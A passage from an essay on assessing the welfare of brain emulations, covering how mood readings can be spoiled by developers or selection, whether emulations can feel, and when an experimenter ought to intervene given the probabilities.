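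Deep brain stimulation provides a milder example. When the doctors in Alagapan and colleagues' trial raised the voltage, the brain score moved toward recovery within a week, but symptom ratings did not change consistently. The score may have changed before the symptoms did, or stimulation may have moved the signal directly. The analysis included only eight voltage changes, so it's hard to say which explanation is right. In the patient who relapsed, the improvement in the score lasted only after the doctors had raised the voltage three times, so an experimenter who looked only at the score after the first increase would have been too optimistic.

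Self-reports and other expressions of distress are open to the same problem. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for language models rather than brain emulations. The paper cites an experiment in which a small amount of extra training removed the frustration a model expressed when users kept rejecting its answers. It proposes checking whether several measures agree, whether the supposed state predicts behaviour in new settings, and whether a retrained model still differs from the original when both have the same conversation history.

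These checks would work quite well on an emulation. If a developer reports that Emma's mood has improved, her sleep, her judgments of faces and her interest in things nobody rewarded during training should improve too. The original and adjusted versions could start from the same saved state and live through the same week. A change that shows up only in the monitored parameter is probably an adjustment to the monitor's input. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence if the developer knew about all of them in advance, so an outside inspector should keep some secret.

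A developer can also spoil a measure unintentionally. Suppose a developer runs many versions of an emulation and deletes those with low readings. In the worked example, 84 of the 100 versions in low mood would survive, all with normal readings. If the developer then copies and further adjusts the survivors, it will tend to accumulate versions whose low mood doesn't affect the reading.

### What to do about an alarm

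Whether a 15% chance of low mood justifies acting depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed case would do. A false alarm might waste a day of computing or interrupt a contented emulation, while a missed case could leave an emulation suffering for a long time, possibly in many copies and at high speed.

Some responses to a reading would do more harm than others. Pausing an emulation does little harm if it can resume where it left off, but restoring it from an earlier backup erases everything it has experienced since. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, calls this a partial death and says it seems less bad than an ordinary one. An emulated person might disagree if the restoration erased a year rather than an afternoon.

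An emulation may not be able to suffer at all, but Sandberg advises presuming that it can if its original could. BioEdge explains that, on this principle, mistreating a virtual animal would be as wrong as mistreating a real one in a laboratory.

The case against the presumption is that a simulation may not copy what produces feeling. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, whereas a duplicate would share the brain's relevant physical properties and causal processes. On an ordinary computer, a simulated voltage is a stored number, and no current flows between simulated cells. If feeling depends on the physical processes themselves, an emulation could have exactly the same reward parameters, mood score and complaints as its original without feeling anything.

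That argument is a good reason to doubt that emulations are conscious, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows which properties of a brain consciousness requires. Sandberg's principle is a rule for how to act when we don't know. It can be sound advice even if emulations turn out to feel nothing, just as it can be sensible to treat an empty gun as loaded.

The two positions lead to very different thresholds. If missing real suffering is 20 times as bad as intervening needlessly, intervention is worthwhile whenever the chance of suffering is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. The chance of suffering is the chance of low mood multiplied by the chance that the emulation can feel anything. The table uses the perfect reading from the worked example and treats any felt low mood as suffering.

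| Chance that the emulation can feel | Chance of suffering after an alarm | Chance after a normal reading | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Sandberg's presumption) | 15% | 9.4% | Always intervene |
| 40% | 6% | 4% | Intervene only after an alarm |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.9% | Never intervene |

Under Sandberg's presumption, the reading hardly matters, because the experimenter should act unless it is about 2.5 standard deviations above the healthy average, and almost no reading would be that high. A strong sceptic can also ignore the reading, so it changes the decision only for someone whose view is between these two. A signal as good as Alagapan and colleagues' classifier would be more useful to someone who accepts the presumption, because a normal result would lower the chance of low mood to about 4.5%, just under the threshold.

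The experimenter could follow "always intervene" without shutting everything down. She could respond to a mildly low reading with a minor step, such as a pause and a few more tests, and save drastic measures for emulations that also do badly on those tests. She could also improve conditions for all the emulations without waiting for an alarm.

The presumption also applies to the research needed to make readings trustworthy. To find out whether a parameter falls with mood, someone would have to stress emulated mice and see what changes. Restoring a frightened mouse from a saved state and running it a thousand times would make the measurement more precise, but if the mouse can suffer, it would suffer in every run.
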